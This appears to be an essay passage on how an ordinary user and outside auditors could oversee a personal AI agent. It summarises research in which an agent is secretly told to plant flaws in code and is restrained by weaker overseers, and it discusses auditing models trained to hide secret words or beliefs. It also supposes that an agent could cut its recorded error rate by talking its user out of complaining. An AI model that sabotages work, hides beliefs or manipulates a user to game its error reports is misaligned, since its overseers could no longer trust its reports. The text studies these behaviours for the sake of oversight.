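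The measured rates came close to the target in two very different tests. In 300 coding tasks, a stronger agent sometimes had secret instructions to put a flaw in its work, and the weaker overseers saw only part of each project. With a 10% target, 9.7% of the tasks ended with a flawed solution, compared with 55% without restraint. The restraint also reduced the share of tasks solved from 29% to 15.3%, not far above the 12% that the default solutions achieved. In a text adventure game where the loss was avoidable unethical behaviour, the rate was 10.9% for the same target, compared with 21.5% without restraint, and the agent's average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

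This suits Mara's everyday business well. She could choose a low error rate for shopping and correspondence, report what went wrong, and let the agent become more or less cautious as its errors warranted. Neither she nor the overseers would need to understand its reasons.

It suits the house badly. The method guarantees that after N actions the average loss is at most

α + (K + 1)/N

where K depends on how far the starting λ is from a level at which the agent always takes the default. If K is 10 and the target is 10%, the limit is about 11% after a thousand actions and 21% after a hundred. After one action it is more than 1,000%, which is no limit at all.

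The method also depends on observing losses. It can allow for late reports by adding D/N to the limit, where D is the longest delay, counted in actions. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions a day and Mara needs a year to find out whether she regrets a sale. D is then about 18,000, and the extra term would take ten years to fall to 10 percentage points. If the agent learned of its losses only from her complaints, it could lower its recorded error rate by talking her out of complaining.

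A long-run rate treats all losses of the same size alike, and no loss can count for more than 1, so the agent could sell the house wrongly, handle nine grocery orders well and still meet a 10% target. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* says that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. Mara would do better to require her own approval for selling the house, whatever the value of λ.

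### What a laboratory has and Mara lacks

A laboratory has access to a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training, and can read or alter its activations. It can run a thousand copies, discard them and start again. It can also pay for months of work and ask outsiders to repeat the tests. Mara typically has only an app that shows her the agent's answers, so she can't run an oracle on it or suppress one of its assumptions. She also can't repeat a test on herself, because she remembers the last one. She has to pay for a second opinion, and it may end up coming from another model by the same developer.

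Shared auditors could make up for Mara's lack of access and expertise. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit. They want rules to stop developers from removing such features or hiding them in a settings menu. They also propose that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators test whether the features work as expected. If Mara deleted "resents the house" from her agent's memory, she couldn't easily tell whether the agent had inferred it again from her old messages. An auditor could test for this by making the same deletion for hundreds of invented users and comparing what the agent recommended before and after.

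Auditors could test readings of the agent's internal model in a similar way. Researchers already train models to hold a secret word without saying it, then test whether a tool can find it. An auditor could give a model a hidden belief about an invented user and count how often a dashboard revealed it. Mara could rely on the result only if her own agent ran the version the auditor had tested. An auditor who depended on the developer for fees and access might hesitate to publish a bad result. A group of users could pay the fees instead, but they would still need the developer, or a law, to grant access to the weights.

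Pooled records could supply the repeated trials. If 300 people each had to decide what to do with a parent's house, and their agents sealed a forecast for each decision, a shared registry could collect more trials in a year or two than Mara could in a lifetime. It would also show quickly if a new version of the agent predicted people worse than the old one. The registry could work with just the type of decision, the version of the agent, and whether the forecast was right, without anyone's messages. It could also recruit people for the longer experiment needed to test claims about reflective wishes.

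Pooling has its own weaknesses. The agents would share a model and its mistakes, so 300 of their forecasts would provide less evidence than 300 independent ones. People who agreed to share their records might also be easier to predict than those who refused. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall might be right every time about 90% of people and half the time about the other 10%, and Mara could well be in that 10%. The registry could limit the comparison to people who had made similarly unusual choices, but it might have only a dozen of them, and twelve correct forecasts in a row support an accuracy of only about 78%.
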